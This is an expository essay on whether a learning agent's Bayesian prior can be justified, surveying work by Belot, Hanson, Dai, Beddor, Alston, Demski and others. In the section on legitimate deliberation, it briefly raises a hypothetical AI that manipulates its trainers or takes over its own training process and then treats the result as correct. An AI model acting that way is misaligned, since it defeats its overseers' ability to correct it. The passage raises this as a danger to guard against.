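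Belot proves that every prior has an infinite failure set, and that any finite string is the start of some sequence in that set. He then considers "open-minded" priors, under which no finite amount of data settles the agent's opinion for good. One example gives half its weight to a fair coin and spreads the other half over all the eventually constant sequences, with weights that fall quickly enough. The failure set of an open-minded prior is large in a topological sense, which can be defined with a game. Two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns to add a finite string of bits. Belot calls a set of sequences typical if Player 2 can always force the finished sequence into it. To force it into the failure set, Player 2 adds zeros on each turn until the agent thinks the sequence is probably constant from then on, then adds bits that contradict the leading candidates until the agent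 thinks it probably isn't. The agent keeps changing its mind forever, whatever Player 1 adds.

Every prior nevertheless gives its own failure set a probability of zero. Belot objects that a Bayesian agent therefore can't admit that it might fail at this problem, whereas people can choose and endorse a method while still thinking there is some chance it will fail. He doesn't blame the agent for failing, because every method of answering this question fails on many sequences. Avoiding open-minded priors doesn't solve the problem, because the same mismatch arises for calibration. In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, Belot proves that every forecasting system is miscalibrated on a typical sequence, while Bayesian forecasters are certain that they are calibrated.

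### Whether a Bayesian can be humble

In *Bayesian humility*, Elga (2015) replies that the theorems assume countable additivity, which some Bayesians reject. This is the rule that, for an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities, the probability that one of them holds is the sum of their separate probabilities. Without it, an agent could give a probability of 1/2 to "always 0" and 1/2 to "a 1 will appear at some point", but zero to a 1 appearing at any particular step. Its probability for "always 0" would then stay at 1/2 however many zeros it saw. If the sequence were all zeros, the agent would never converge to the truth, and it would have given this failure a probability of 1/2 from the start.

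In that example, humility exposes the agent to an infinite log loss if a 1 ever appears. Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, defend a similar solution. Gong and colleagues (2021) object that the proposals permit "deceptive" probabilities, which converge to certainty in a false hypothesis, and they deny that this counts as modesty. Dawid had also assumed countable additivity, but he believed that giving it up would not change his general conclusion. *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022) mentions that Bayesians who use imprecise probabilities also escape Belot's charge. None of these options is available to an agent with a universal mixture, which is countably additive by construction, unless its developer gives it a different kind of prior.

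Other critics object to the topology. In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Kadane, Schervish and colleagues argue that Belot's standard defeats itself, because meeting it requires extreme opinions in advance about matters such as long-run frequencies. In the game, Player 2 can always add enough 1s to push their frequency above 99%, and then enough 0s to bring it below 1%. A typical sequence therefore has no long-run frequency, and an agent that took "typical" as a guide to what to expect would have to be sure that no coin's frequency of heads ever settles down. Kadane, Schervish and colleagues propose that modesty should mean being willing to let new facts resolve disputes. *Pride and Probability* adds that for several natural classes of problem, the agent converges to the truth on a typical sequence, but every sufficiently complex class contains problems for which it doesn't.

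The reply about frequencies seems right, so the fact that failure is typical doesn't suggest that it is likely. But a weaker point still follows from Dawid's theorem. An agent assigns zero probability to its own long-run failure whether or not its prior suits the problem, so its confidence is no evidence that the prior is good. Over a finite period it can be a little less confident. The agent that gives heads a probability of 0.7 allows about a 5% chance of four or fewer heads in ten tosses, though it would attribute that result to bad luck.

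### Better approximations to the agent's own standard

Real agents are not perfectly coherent, so they can criticize themselves to some extent. An agent with limited computing power calculates only a rough version of the prior it is trying to use, and it can judge that rough version against the intended prior.

Suppose an agent's quick method gives heads a probability of 0.5, while a full calculation from the agent's own hypotheses would give 0.7. Judged by the full calculation, the quick method's expected log loss is 0.119 bits per toss higher. The agent can see that the full calculation would be worth doing without knowing its result, if it takes little enough computing time. The agent might also notice that its probabilities for exclusive outcomes add up to more than one, or that a time limit has removed a hypothesis it meant to include. People have improved their reasoning this way, by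 learning probability theory and comparing their habits with it.

This kind of correction can be extensive, but it moves the agent towards the standard it already has. If an agent on machine B gets a larger computer, it will calculate B's forecasts more accurately and become surer of the switch after step 1,000. The agent's rough numbers can also be so inaccurate that it doesn't recognise the better method when it finds it.

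### Learning where the prior came from

An agent might also learn something about the origin of its prior that gives it reason to distrust that prior. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) gives the example of someone who strongly believes that fleas sing, then learns that experimenters altered people's brains to give them odd beliefs. It seems irrational for this person to keep believing that fleas sing. Hanson makes the same point in a later post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, with the example of a probe that randomly changes a person's prior. The person would presumably want to reverse the change.

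The usual models can't express this thought, because in them every agent's prior is the same in every possible state of the world. An agent can't be uncertain about what prior it was going to get. Hanson therefore adds an earlier stage, in which an imaginary "pre-agent" has a pre-prior, written q. It assigns probabilities to ordinary events and also to which priors nature will hand out. Hanson then proposes a condition that he calls pre-rationality:

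q(E | the agent receives prior p) = p(E)

In words, the agent's prior should be what the pre-agent would come to believe on learning which prior it had been given. (With several agents, the condition covers everyone's priors at once.)

The condition is stronger than it looks. Wei Dai works through an example in *Re-understanding Robin Hanson's Pre-Rationality*. A programmer is building a robot that will forecast a single toss of coin A. To choose the robot's prior, the programmer tosses another coin, B. If B lands heads, the robot gets an optimistic prior that gives heads on A a probability of 0.6. If B lands tails, it gets a pessimistic prior that gives 0.4. A pre-rational robot would need a pre-prior like this:

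| | A lands heads | A lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| B lands heads, robot is optimistic | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| B lands tails, robot is pessimistic | 0.20 | 0.30 |

For this table to hold, the robot would have to believe that the programmer's toss was correlated with the toss it was going to forecast. But the programmer says that the coins are independent, and if the robot accepts this, q must give heads on A the same probability in both rows. The condition then requires the two priors to agree about A. They don't, so the robot isn't pre-rational.

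Hanson was writing about disagreement between people. Two astronomers with the same data might explain their dispute over whether the universe is finite by saying that they have different priors. Under pre-rationality, each must believe that his own prior would have been different if the universe were different, and that the other's prior carries no further information. These beliefs are hard to reconcile with the idea that genes shape people's priors, since Mendelian inheritance works the same way for all siblings and has no connection with cosmology. Hanson concludes that people who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same prior.

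### What the robot should do about it

Suppose the robot woke up optimistic and now wants to be pre-rational. In the discussion of Dai's post, Hanson suggests keeping a reasonable pre-prior and changing the prior to whatever the pre-rationality condition then requires. Dai answers that the prior would stay the same, because the robot would base its pre-prior on its own best estimate for coin A, which is 0.6. It therefore thinks that A had a 0.6 probability of heads whichever way B landed. Conditioning on having received the optimistic prior gives 0.6 again, and the robot concludes that it was lucky and its pessimistic counterpart would have been wrong. A pessimistic robot would reason the same way and keep 0.4. The self-preference result applies to the pre-prior too. The plan would work if the robot adopted the programmer's view that A is fair, but then it would be deferring to someone else's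 prior.

The condition may also demand too much. A commenter on the same post imagines a lottery whose prizes are AI construction kits. Riana wins and builds an AI that correctly gives a lottery ticket one chance in a thousand of winning. If Sally had won, she would have built an AI that gave her next ticket one chance in ten, because she is superstitious. Riana's AI knows this and considers Sally's AI mistaken. That seems sensible, but it violates pre-rationality, which would require Sally's tickets to have better odds in the world where she won. Hanson agreed that Riana's AI is not pre-rational as he defined the term. He said his main aim was to show that sane people who know each other to be sane can't reasonably blame a disagreement on their priors.

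In *Reflections on Pre-Rationality*, Dai asks why the argument should apply only to beliefs. People also get their values partly from a genetic lottery, so by the same reasoning everyone should have the same values, which he considers absurd. Hanson replies that beliefs are about the world, so they shouldn't vary when only the believer varies, whereas values are about the person.

Dai also suggests a reason for the robot to move to 0.5. The two possible robots are mirror images, so each can infer that if it moved to 0.5, the other would have done the same. By the optimistic robot's own reckoning, it would lose 0.029 bits by moving, while the pessimistic robot would gain 0.088 bits. If the optimistic robot cares equally about both possibilities, it should move. Dai was not sure that this is the right way to think about it. The argument also works only because the two priors are symmetrical,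 and it depends on the robot caring how well it would have forecast in a world it knows isn't actual.

In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, Abram Demski shares Hanson's intuition that something is wrong with the robot's position, even though it breaks no law of probability, but he doubts the remedy. No actual agent has a pre-prior, so it is unclear why a condition on pre-priors should persuade an agent that reasons without one. Demski also objects that Hanson requires the agent to first learn certain background facts about its origin, but doesn't explain what its prior must be like for those facts to produce the right correction.

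Demski gives an example in which the correction works. Cosmic rays occasionally alter a robot's stored probabilities. Its designers can't prevent this, but they can make the robot repair its beliefs when it finds evidence that a ray has hit a particular memory cell, so long as the damage isn't too great. Unlike Dai's programmer, they have the robot treat its stored numbers as a record that may be corrupt, and they give it other beliefs from which to restore them. Dai's programmer could have done something similar by giving the robot a forecast of 0.5 and a note reading "0.6", along with some trust in the note. On learning that a coin toss had produced the note, the robot would go back to 0.5 by ordinary updating. But then 0.5 would have been its prior all along. Facts about a belief's origin can correct it if the prior already relates such facts to accuracy, but the part of the prior that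 relates them isn't checked in this way.

### The aliens' black box

A hypothesis that the prior excludes is harder to recover. Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagines that an advanced alien civilisation contacts Earth and announces that some laws of physics are not computable. The aliens offer to sell black boxes that solve the halting problem, at a rate of one question an hour, and supply a free sample that nobody may open. The best scientists test it in every way they can think of and find no evidence that it isn't what the aliens say.

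Most people would start out sceptical of the claim that the box will always answer every question correctly, and gradually take it more seriously. An agent with a universal prior can't do this, because all its hypotheses are computable in one sense or another and none of them implies that the claim is true. The agent therefore always gives the claim a probability of zero, even though its designers can easily imagine the possibility it rules out. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai says that such an agent would be unable to realise that its prior is wrong.

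Humans might struggle to tell a real box from a fake. Hal Finney (2005), replying on the same mailing list, raised the possibility that P equals NP, which would mean that a computer can quickly find any solution it can quickly check. Nobody knows whether this is true. If it is, and the aliens have a practical method for finding such solutions, an ordinary computer inside the box could find every proof short enough for humans to verify, and so pass most of the tests humans can set.

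Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a different answer in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, in the discussion that followed Dai (2009). He said that Solomonoff's prior is meant to do as well as any computable way of assigning probabilities, not to assume that the universe is computable. If a computer could carry out a person's reasoning about uncomputable boxes, then that reasoning is among the agent's hypotheses, and the agent's regret relative to the person is bounded as usual.

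This defence is surprisingly strong for the exact prior. Suppose the agent asks the box about the first million programs in alphabetical order. A fairly short program can reproduce all the answers if it contains the number of those programs that halt, which takes 20 bits to write down. It runs them all side by side until that many have halted, and the rest never will. The agent's total loss over the million answers is therefore at most 20 bits plus the length of the rest of the short program, and the agent soon predicts the box almost perfectly. For longer lists, this limit rises by about one bit each time the number of questions doubles. A prior that gave a real box one chance in a billion would never lose more than 30 bits relative to that hypothesis, so there is a gap between the two priors, but it grows very slowly.

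An agent that has to finish its calculations gets much less from this argument, because the program runs for longer than any practical time limit. Even the ideal agent, which can expect the next thousand answers to be right and buy the box on that basis, can't give any weight to the aliens' account of physics. That could matter if its goals depended on whether the account was true.

The developer could enlarge the prior to include halting oracles. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, also by Dai, argues that the larger prior would have the same kind of gap one level up. Suppose the new prior covers everything definable in some richer logic. By a well-known theorem, no logic of this kind can define its own notion of truth. So if the aliens return with a box that decides which statements of that logic are true, the new agent also gives their claim zero probability.

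His second argument adapts Berry's paradox, the puzzle about "the smallest number that nobody can name in under twenty words", which seems to name that number in fewer. Given any prior P over the whole numbers and a tiny threshold that has a short name, "the smallest number to which P gives a probability below the threshold" is a short description of a number. A prior that gave a fair amount of weight to everything with a short description would have to give it to this number, but P by definition doesn't. The argument relies on descriptions that mention P itself, and a defender can refuse to count those. But people can understand such a description once someone has written P down, so any prior they write down will omit or undervalue something they can describe.

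### What people do when they notice such a gap

Dai finds it puzzling that humans can assess their own priors, since thinking about universal priors would not have helped foragers survive or reproduce. He offers three guesses: nearly all possible minds can do philosophy, and ideal Bayesian agents are an odd exception; the ability is a by-product of something else that evolution selected for; or the ability is rare and humans were lucky. He says he doesn't know how to tell which is right.

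One explanation is that people have a wider prior than the one they wrote down, which gave uncomputable physics some weight from the start. They would then notice the gap through ordinary updating, or by comparing a formal proposal with the standard it was meant to capture, as the bounded agent does when it discovers that its quick method is inaccurate. If so, and if anyone could state that wider prior exactly, Dai's arguments would apply to it too, and people would have blind spots of their own.

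Yudkowsky's reply suggests that someone who finds the aliens credible is only running a computable process that produces certain words and forecasts. The sentence "this box solves the halting problem" is a finite string, and a brain can write, discuss and bet on it by finite means. The universal agent could match the forecasts, and it might even predict the words, since the people who say them are part of its data.

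It is also possible that people have no fixed prior. Kadane observed that to state a complete distribution, a forecaster would have to anticipate every future discovery and say in advance how it would affect each forecast, which no human can do. People think of some hypotheses, assign them rough probabilities, and adjust these when somebody proposes a new hypothesis. This account seems to best describe what happened with universal priors. Researchers wrote down a formal rule, tried it on imaginary cases such as the aliens' box, and found that its results conflicted with judgements they had reached by other means. An ideal Bayesian agent has only a single set of probabilities, so it has no separate judgements to check them against.

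A developer could try to build an agent that revises its prior as people do. That agent would sometimes change its probabilities for reasons other than new evidence, so it would lose the protection that coherence gives. As Dawid warned about recalibration, nothing guarantees that the new distribution will forecast better than the old one.

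## Whether a prior can be justified without circularity

A developer defending a prior will probably start with its record, but this defence is circular. Agents that expect patterns to continue have predicted well so far, while agents that expect patterns to break have predicted badly. That record favours the first kind of prior only if what has worked will keep working, which is the kind of assumption a prior is supposed to supply.

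In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky (2008) shows how the same evidence can support opposite conclusions. Suppose someone draws nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. One observer assumes that each ball has the same unknown chance of being red and starts out treating every possible chance as equally likely. This observer gives the next ball a 4/11 probability of being red. Another observer believes the urn began with ten red and ten white balls, so each white ball drawn makes red more likely. With seven red and four white balls left, this observer gives red a probability of 7/11. Yudkowsky then imagines beings who reason about everything like the second observer. Their predictions keep failing, but when asked why they keep their method, they answer, "Because it's never worked for us before!", which is a good reason by their own prior.

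### Counting what fits the data

The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this problem. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate them with functions that take a whole number from 0 to 18 and return another number in the same range. Suppose we observe that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and want to predict f(0). Sixteen inputs remain, each with 19 possible outputs, so 19^16 (about 288 quintillion) functions fit the observations. For each possible value of f(0), 19^15 of these functions give that value. A learner that starts by treating all functions as equally probable therefore gives each value of f(0) a probability of 1/19, the same as before it saw any observations.

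Most people would guess that f(x) = x. But the function

x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19

also fits, and gives f(0) = 9. It looks like cheating, since the last part is there only to vanish at the three observed inputs. One could object that the function comes from a family of 130,321 cubic formulas, and that so large a family will contain something to fit almost any three observations. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that it also belongs to a small family. Multiplied out, it begins x³ − 4x², and if we fix those two terms and vary the rest we get 361 functions, exactly as many as there are straight lines. Statistical learning theory gives a reason to prefer small families, because a function from a small family that fits the data seen so far will probably fit new data about equally well. It doesn't say which small family to use.

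Experience with earlier problems does not supply the missing justification, because learning which assumptions work is another learning problem and the same count applies to it. Suppose the learner has met a thousand such problems, seen the whole function each time, and found f(x) = x every time. The next problem could still involve any of 19^19 functions, and each of them is consistent with that history in equally many ways.

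The same argument applies to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born to compute one function. Each day the creatures receive one input, and only those that return it unchanged survive. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, one creature in 6,859 is left. If all functions were equally common at the start, only one survivor in 19 will pass the test on day four, which is no better than chance. Natural selection can produce good learners only if functions of the right kind were already more common in the first population. This may well have been the case on Earth, where molecules perhaps form simple computing devices more readily than complicated ones.

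The count shows that a prior can't be defended from data alone. It doesn't show that all priors are equally good, because we can conclude that a learner should expect to fail only if we give every function the same weight, and that is a prior too. A defence therefore needs something besides data, and what is available differs between the developer and the agent.

A developer can defend an agent's prior without relying on that prior, although she usually relies on her own. The agent can judge its prior only by using that same prior, so a useful test of its defence is whether an agent with a bad prior could offer the same defence.

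### The prior as a premise

Subjectivists accept that the prior has no absolute defence. The philosopher Colin Howson, whom Sterkenburg cites, treats Bayesian reasoning as a kind of logic in which the prior is a premise and the agent's conclusions are justified relative to it.

In *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* (2026), Beddor objects that requiring only coherence is far too permissive. He imagines Ira, who is certain from birth that the Moon is made of green cheese and that goblins control all puppies. Ira's probabilities are coherent, so Ira is rational by this standard, even though no evidence logically compatible with these beliefs will shake them. Forbidding certainty about anything that could be false barely helps, since an Ira who gave the cheese theory a probability of 0.99 would seem hardly more sensible.

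A subjectivist can answer that Ira's mistake is in his premises, and that people don't blame logic when someone argues validly from a false premise. This seems a fair reply, but the analogy with logic is imperfect because a logician can leave a premise undecided, while an agent with a single prior must give the next observation a definite probability.

Subjectivism gives neither the agent nor its developer a reason to prefer one coherent prior to another. Sterkenburg concludes that because a prior is "strictly unjustified", people who build learning systems should work out what their system assumes and what kinds of data those assumptions suit. The developer can then compare the assumptions with what she knows about the task, but the agent can't do this independently because its view of the task already depends on those assumptions.

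### Being right without being able to show it

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a source that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can prove this. Beddor extends it to priors. He scores a probability as 1 minus its squared distance from the truth value (1 or 0), and averages the scores over all situations relevantly similar to the agent's. A prior is justified only if its average is high enough, and he suggests setting the threshold at the best score the agent can achieve.

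Suppose it rains in half of the similar situations. A probability of 0.9 for rain then scores 0.59 on average, a probability of 0.2 scores 0.66, and a probability of 0.5 scores 0.75, which is the maximum. For any finite set of situations, the best prior assigns equal probability to each of them and zero to all others. Ira fails the test badly, because the Moon is made of rock in every situation much like ours. A prior that makes it likely that the next emerald is grue also fails if unobserved emeralds in such situations are mostly green.

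The same test separates the agents on machines A and B, whose predictions differ for step 1,001 of a stream of zeros. If similar streams stay at 0, A's prior is justified on this point and B's is not, even though both agents have the same data and reason without error. But neither agent can find out which prior is justified before the step arrives. Beddor accepts this consequence. An agent whose prior makes it less confident of green after each green emerald will expect its own way of learning to be the most reliable, and will be mistaken. On this view, an agent can therefore have a justified prior without being able to defend it.

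A long-standing objection to reliabilism imagines two people, Gwen and Ben, who have the same fundamental beliefs about the world, but a demon controls Ben's world and makes appearances misleading. Ben's beliefs are unreliable, so reliabilism seems to imply that he is unjustified, even though he has done nothing that Gwen didn't do. Beddor mentions two replies. One is that Ben may be blameless without being justified. The other is that reliability may need to be judged by how his faculties work under normal conditions, which don't include demons. The second reply is harder to apply to a machine, because a newly built agent has no long history to establish which conditions are normal for it, so someone would have to specify them.

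A more important difficulty for a developer is that deciding which situations are relevant amounts to choosing the prior, because the best prior spreads its probability equally over those situations. For example, if they include as many streams that switch after 1,000 steps as streams that don't, the best forecast for step 1,001 is one half. Beddor can reply that nobody has to choose, because facts about the world determine which situations are close to the agent's or normal for it. That would explain how a prior can be justified, but the developer would still have to estimate those facts using her own beliefs. A developer with Ira's beliefs will install Ira's prior and consider it reliable. A developer's defence of the agent's prior is therefore only as good as her own starting point, but it need not be circular in the sense of assuming the agent's prior.

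### Matching the best available method

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach tried to defend induction by arguing that it would succeed if any method could, without showing that it would succeed. He proposed expecting the frequency seen so far to continue, which works in the long run whenever frequencies settle down. Sterkenburg reports that Reichenbach's defense was ultimately unconvincing, but that a newer version, Gerhard Schurz's meta-induction, looks more promising. Meta-induction applies induction to methods of prediction instead of to events.

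In the version Sterkenburg sets out, an aggregator averages the forecasts of the available methods and shifts weight towards those that have predicted well. This is the Bayesian mixture with methods in place of hypotheses, so the same regret bound applies. If a thousand methods start with equal weights, the aggregator loses at most ten bits more than the best method.

The proof does not assume that successful methods will stay successful. If the method that has done best so far starts to fail, its weight falls and the bound still holds. The bound is also consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems, because it guarantees only that the aggregator will do nearly as well as its best member, and even that member may do badly.

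This gives the developer an argument against the learner that never learns, which always forecasts one half. Suppose she gives half the weight to that forecast and the other half to a universal mixture. Whatever the data, the resulting agent loses at most one bit more than the learner that never learns. If a 20-bit program generates the data, the agent loses at most 21 bits over a million steps, while the learner that never learns loses a million bits. She can prefer the agent without believing that the world is regular, as long as she cares about how much more she could lose than with the alternatives. But that is already a choice of standard, and someone certain that the data were random would see no reason to accept even one extra bit of loss.

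The same argument supports including machine B. After 1,000 zeros, A and B both have perfect records, so an aggregator that started with equal weights on them forecasts one half for the next step. With different starting weights it makes a different forecast, and the theorem still applies. Meta-induction therefore favours a broad prior but doesn't settle the weights, which determine the forecast whenever methods with equally good records disagree. Schurz's emphasis on methods that people can use narrows the set of candidates, and Ebtekar and colleagues built their information vantage point on it. But, as before, which methods are easy to reach depends on the developer's own vantage point.

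Sterkenburg raises the further problem that an aggregator covering every computable method could not itself be computable, by Putnam's diagonal argument, so it wouldn't be an available method. A developer can avoid this by aggregating a finite list of methods that she can run. The promise then covers only those methods, which is less than Reichenbach wanted but more than subjectivism offers.

This defence works for both parties. An agent can check the proof for itself. The size of the bound depends on the agent's starting weights, but the bound holds on any data, whether or not those weights were well chosen. But the defence can't be used to tell a good agent from a bad one. The agent on machine B can prove the same theorem about its own mixture, and so can a dogmatic agent, even if it keeps avoiding the action that would correct it.

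### Using a method to examine itself

Another response is to accept some circularity and ask how much harm it does. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) studies the problem for sense perception. If you think you see a goldfinch outside the window, I can check by looking myself or by setting up a camera, but then somebody has to look at the photograph. An argument that perception is reliable because 97% of a large sample of perceptual beliefs proved true also depends on perception for its evidence.

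Alston separates this from ordinary circular reasoning. An argument is logically circular if its conclusion is one of its premises, which makes it useless. The argument from the track record of perception doesn't have that fault, because its premises are about goldfinches and trees. It is *epistemically* circular, meaning that anyone who uses it relies in practice on the conclusion to accept the premises. Alston thinks memory and inductive reasoning are probably like perception in that every otherwise good argument for trusting them relies on them.

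He also argues that an epistemically circular argument can still justify its conclusion. A person can be justified in believing that there is a tree ahead simply because it looks that way and nothing counts strongly against it. She doesn't first have to justify the claim that her eyes are reliable. If she did, she would also have to justify the claim that her eyesight together with this first justification was reliable, and so on without end. Her beliefs about trees and other things she sees can therefore serve as evidence that her eyes are reliable.

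The circularity still causes two problems. The argument can't convince anyone who truly doubts perception, since that person will reject the premises. And if someone demands an argument for every premise, the reliability of perception soon becomes one of the premises, which makes the reasoning logically circular. Complete justification, in which every premise is defended, is impossible for our basic sources of belief.

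Yudkowsky's beings could make an argument of the same form, since by their own standards a long series of failures supports their method. Alston doesn't have to say that they are justified. He claims that circularity alone doesn't prevent justification, but he also thinks that a source must be reliable to confer it. The beings' source is unreliable, so it gives them no justification. But they can't tell from the form of their argument that the source is unreliable, which brings back the reliabilist's problem.

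Yudkowsky, who is less concerned with formal justification, proposes to judge Occam's razor as one would judge anything else, by asking how well it has worked, whether the universe seems to be a place where it would work, and how brains came to use it. He has to do this with his own brain, since he has no other. He contrasts his brain with a sheet of paper on which someone has written that everything on it is true and that a helium atom weighs 20 grams. Nothing connects the paper to helium, whereas natural selection would have removed creatures that always expected patterns to break. He admits that this explanation assumes much of what it supports, that no argument would persuade a rock, and that he relies on common sense to tell good circular arguments from bad ones.

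Such an examination is worth much only if it could have gone badly. People sometimes find fault with their own beliefs. Yudkowsky describes believers who lose their faith because, even by the standards of that faith, their prayers ought to have been answered. This can happen because people have many partly independent beliefs and habits of thought, and one can expose a fault in another. But an ideal Bayesian agent always expects its own prior to predict best, so it would pass its own examination whatever its prior was.

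Beddor's fuel gauge example illustrates the same point. Roxanne checks her tank only by reading the gauge. Every day it reads "full", so she concludes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. After a week she decides that the gauge is reliable. A Bayesian can't make this mistake, because her only evidence is the readings, and her confidence in the gauge should rise only as far as they support. Likewise, an agent gets no extra support for its prior by noticing that its conclusions agree with that prior.

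A developer, like anyone else, can benefit from epistemically circular reasoning if her faculties are sound and she is willing to accept a negative result when she examines them. The coherent agent, by contrast, is reassured without any such examination.

### Whether performance can choose between priors

Yudkowsky ends his essay by saying that the point is to win. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, doubt that this settles what to believe. They consider four possible meanings of "winning".

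1. *Avoiding choices that are certain to leave one worse off.* Arguments of this kind show that an agent should behave as if it had some prior, but any prior will do.
2. *Doing well in the long run.* The usual guarantees assume that the agent can keep trying different strategies and see the results. Some decisions are permanent, and people often can't observe the outcomes they care about most.
3. *Having done well in the past.* Someone's gut feelings may be good at judging character and useless for picking shares. To know where a method will keep working, we need beliefs about why it worked, and if we defend those by their past success, we are back where we started.
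4. *Recommending what already seems right.* If we judge actions by their consequences, the fact that we like what a rule recommends is not in itself evidence that following it leads to good ones.

Some writers conclude that people also need principles they accept for their own sake, such as Occam's razor or the principle of indifference. They compare these principles to ethical ones, which people can reflect on and argue about without first proving them objectively true.

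This goes too far if it means that performance never helps to choose a prior. Mingard and colleagues compared networks with different starting parameters, and one setting was clearly better at predicting unseen outputs of simple functions. A developer who expects simple functions has a good reason to use that setting. Clifton and DiGiovanni could answer that she is assuming future tasks will resemble her tests. That is true, but most of the people she might have to convince make the same assumption. Performance can settle a dispute between people who already share enough assumptions, as they do in much of engineering.

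Their own principles also fail to settle many probabilities. Occam's razor favours "always 0" on machine A and the late switch on machine B, and indifference gives different answers for different lists of possibilities. In such cases they favour suspending judgement, which means leaving a probability indeterminate instead of picking a number. They accept that this may sometimes leave a person with no idea what to do. A developer who trusted A and B equally, for example, might say only that the probability of a 0 at step 1,001 is between 0.000001 and 0.999999.

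On this account, the developer defends the prior by appealing to principles that she finds compelling on reflection, though another developer might reject them. The agent has no defence of its own. It can follow a principle that its developer chose, but to judge how well that principle would perform, it has to make predictions from the same prior it is trying to defend.

### Which revisions to accept

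If nobody can begin without assumptions, how people and agents change their assumptions also matters. Demski (2025), in *Legitimate Deliberation*, distinguishes between endorsing a belief and reaching it legitimately. Alice endorses Bob's opinion on a question if she expects that she would adopt it on learning what it was. A well-known principle of rationality requires an agent to endorse its own future opinions in this sense. But people reasonably don't always do so, because they know they will forget things, get tired and perhaps get drunk.

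It can be useful for an AI that humans keep retraining to trust its future opinions completely. If it can predict that its trainers will correct a belief next week, it will correct the belief now. But it might also manipulate its trainers into approving of something, or take over the training process, and then treat the resulting opinion as correct. Demski therefore wants it to accept only future beliefs that it reaches by legitimate means, and to count manipulation as illegitimate.

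He doesn't expect a short definition of legitimacy, and notes that Solomonoff's theory, which captures part of it, leaves open which universal machine to use. He instead lists signs of good reasoning, including several signs of a credible prior. The prior might have done well in tests, dominate the alternatives, or be close to priors that humans justifiably endorse. It might also rest on a proof about frequencies, and his example is the prime number theorem. Around one million, about 7% of whole numbers are prime. An agent that knows only that somebody picked a number at random from that range should start with a probability of about 7% that it is prime, and the reason doesn't depend on the agent's views about induction. This is as close as any prior comes to a defence without circularity, and both the developer and the agent can give it. The defence still relies on the information that the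 choice was random, and few questions about the world have a theorem that supplies a prior.

A commenter on Demski's post objects that people have conflicting ideas of legitimacy, and that slightly different versions could lead to very different results. The commenter advises taking small steps that each look legitimate by present standards. But an agent gets its idea of legitimacy from training, and if that idea is bad enough at the start, the agent may approve the wrong steps. Demski hopes that an approximately legitimate agent, working with humans, would correct its errors instead of multiplying them. He says that supporting this would require a definition of "approximately" under which no agent that qualified could go catastrophically wrong, which his proposal doesn't yet include.

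## How to test and reduce dependence on one prior

Even if a developer can't prove that a prior is right, they can test how much the agent's conclusions depend on it and build the agent to rely on it less. The test, called prior sensitivity analysis, is to repeat the calculation with other priors and report how much the conclusions change.

### Recomputing a conclusion over a range of priors

Suppose some data are 1,024 times as probable under hypothesis h as under its only rival, which amounts to 10 bits of evidence for h. If we measure odds in bits too, updating is just addition:

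| Prior odds on h | Prior probability of h | Posterior odds on h | Posterior probability of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits against | 0.03 | 5 bits in favour | 0.97 |
| Even | 0.5 | 10 bits in favour | 0.999 |
| 5 bits in favour | 0.97 | 15 bits in favour | 0.99997 |
| 20 bits against | 0.000001 | 10 bits against | 0.001 |

For every prior within 5 bits of even odds, the posterior probability of h is at least 0.97, so people with such priors can treat h as settled. Someone who starts 20 bits against h should still think it almost certainly false. An agent that reports only "0.999" hides this difference. A more useful report would give the range of posteriors and add that the conclusion reverses for anyone who starts more than 10 bits against h.

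The calculation doesn't show whether the prior in the last row belongs in the range. The developer may have good reason to leave that prior out if h starts 20 bits behind only because it takes a long program in one programming language. But if a million similar hypotheses have already failed, she has good reason to keep it in, and 10 bits of evidence are not enough for a sound conclusion. For the switch after step 1,000, the zeros don't narrow the spread between machines A and B.

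For exact universal priors, the earlier limit bounds a forecast's odds on other machines without recomputing them. The odds on two machines differ by a factor of at most 2^(c + c′), where c and c′ are the lengths in bits of the interpreters that translate each way between them. If a forecast has odds of 2^50 to one on the agent's machine, it has odds of at least 2^10 to one on every machine for which both interpreters are at most 20 bits long. Interpreters between ordinary programming languages may take many thousands of bits, which makes the limit too loose to be useful.

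### Bayesian brittleness

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) proved in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* that priors can be as close as we like, by a standard measure, and still lead to opposite conclusions from the same data, so it may not be safe to test only priors close to the installed one.

In their first example, a bag holds 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. Someone draws a coin at random and flips ten heads in a row, so the probability that it is the one that always lands heads is about 0.91. A person who thinks the bag holds 100 coins, or who overlooks a slight bias in the fair ones, gets nearly the same answer.

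The trouble arises with measurements on a continuous scale. In the theorem, a model is a family of distributions with a prior over them, and a "small change" replaces each distribution with another less than α away, where α can be any positive number. Distance here means total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any single event. (The result also holds for the Prokhorov distance, which tolerates small shifts in the outcomes as well.) The theorem requires only that very small regions have very small probabilities throughout the model. Then, for every α, once the measurements are precise enough, the changed priors produce posterior estimates that span the full range the original prior allowed, however many data points there are.

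One of their examples shows how this happens. An agent wants to know the average of a quantity between 0 and 1, and takes one reading, 0.5. Its model has a parameter θ, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely, and a θ near 1 means an average near 1. The estimate after the reading is 0.5. A second model is the same, except that readings in a tiny interval around 0.5 are a billion times less probable wherever θ is below 0.999. The narrower the interval, the smaller the total variation distance between the two models. Under the first model, the reading leaves θ about a million times less likely to be above 0.999 than below it. The second model makes the reading a billion times less probable for the lower values, which is more than enough to reverse this, so the estimate becomes nearly 1. A similar change over a different range of θ makes it nearly 0.

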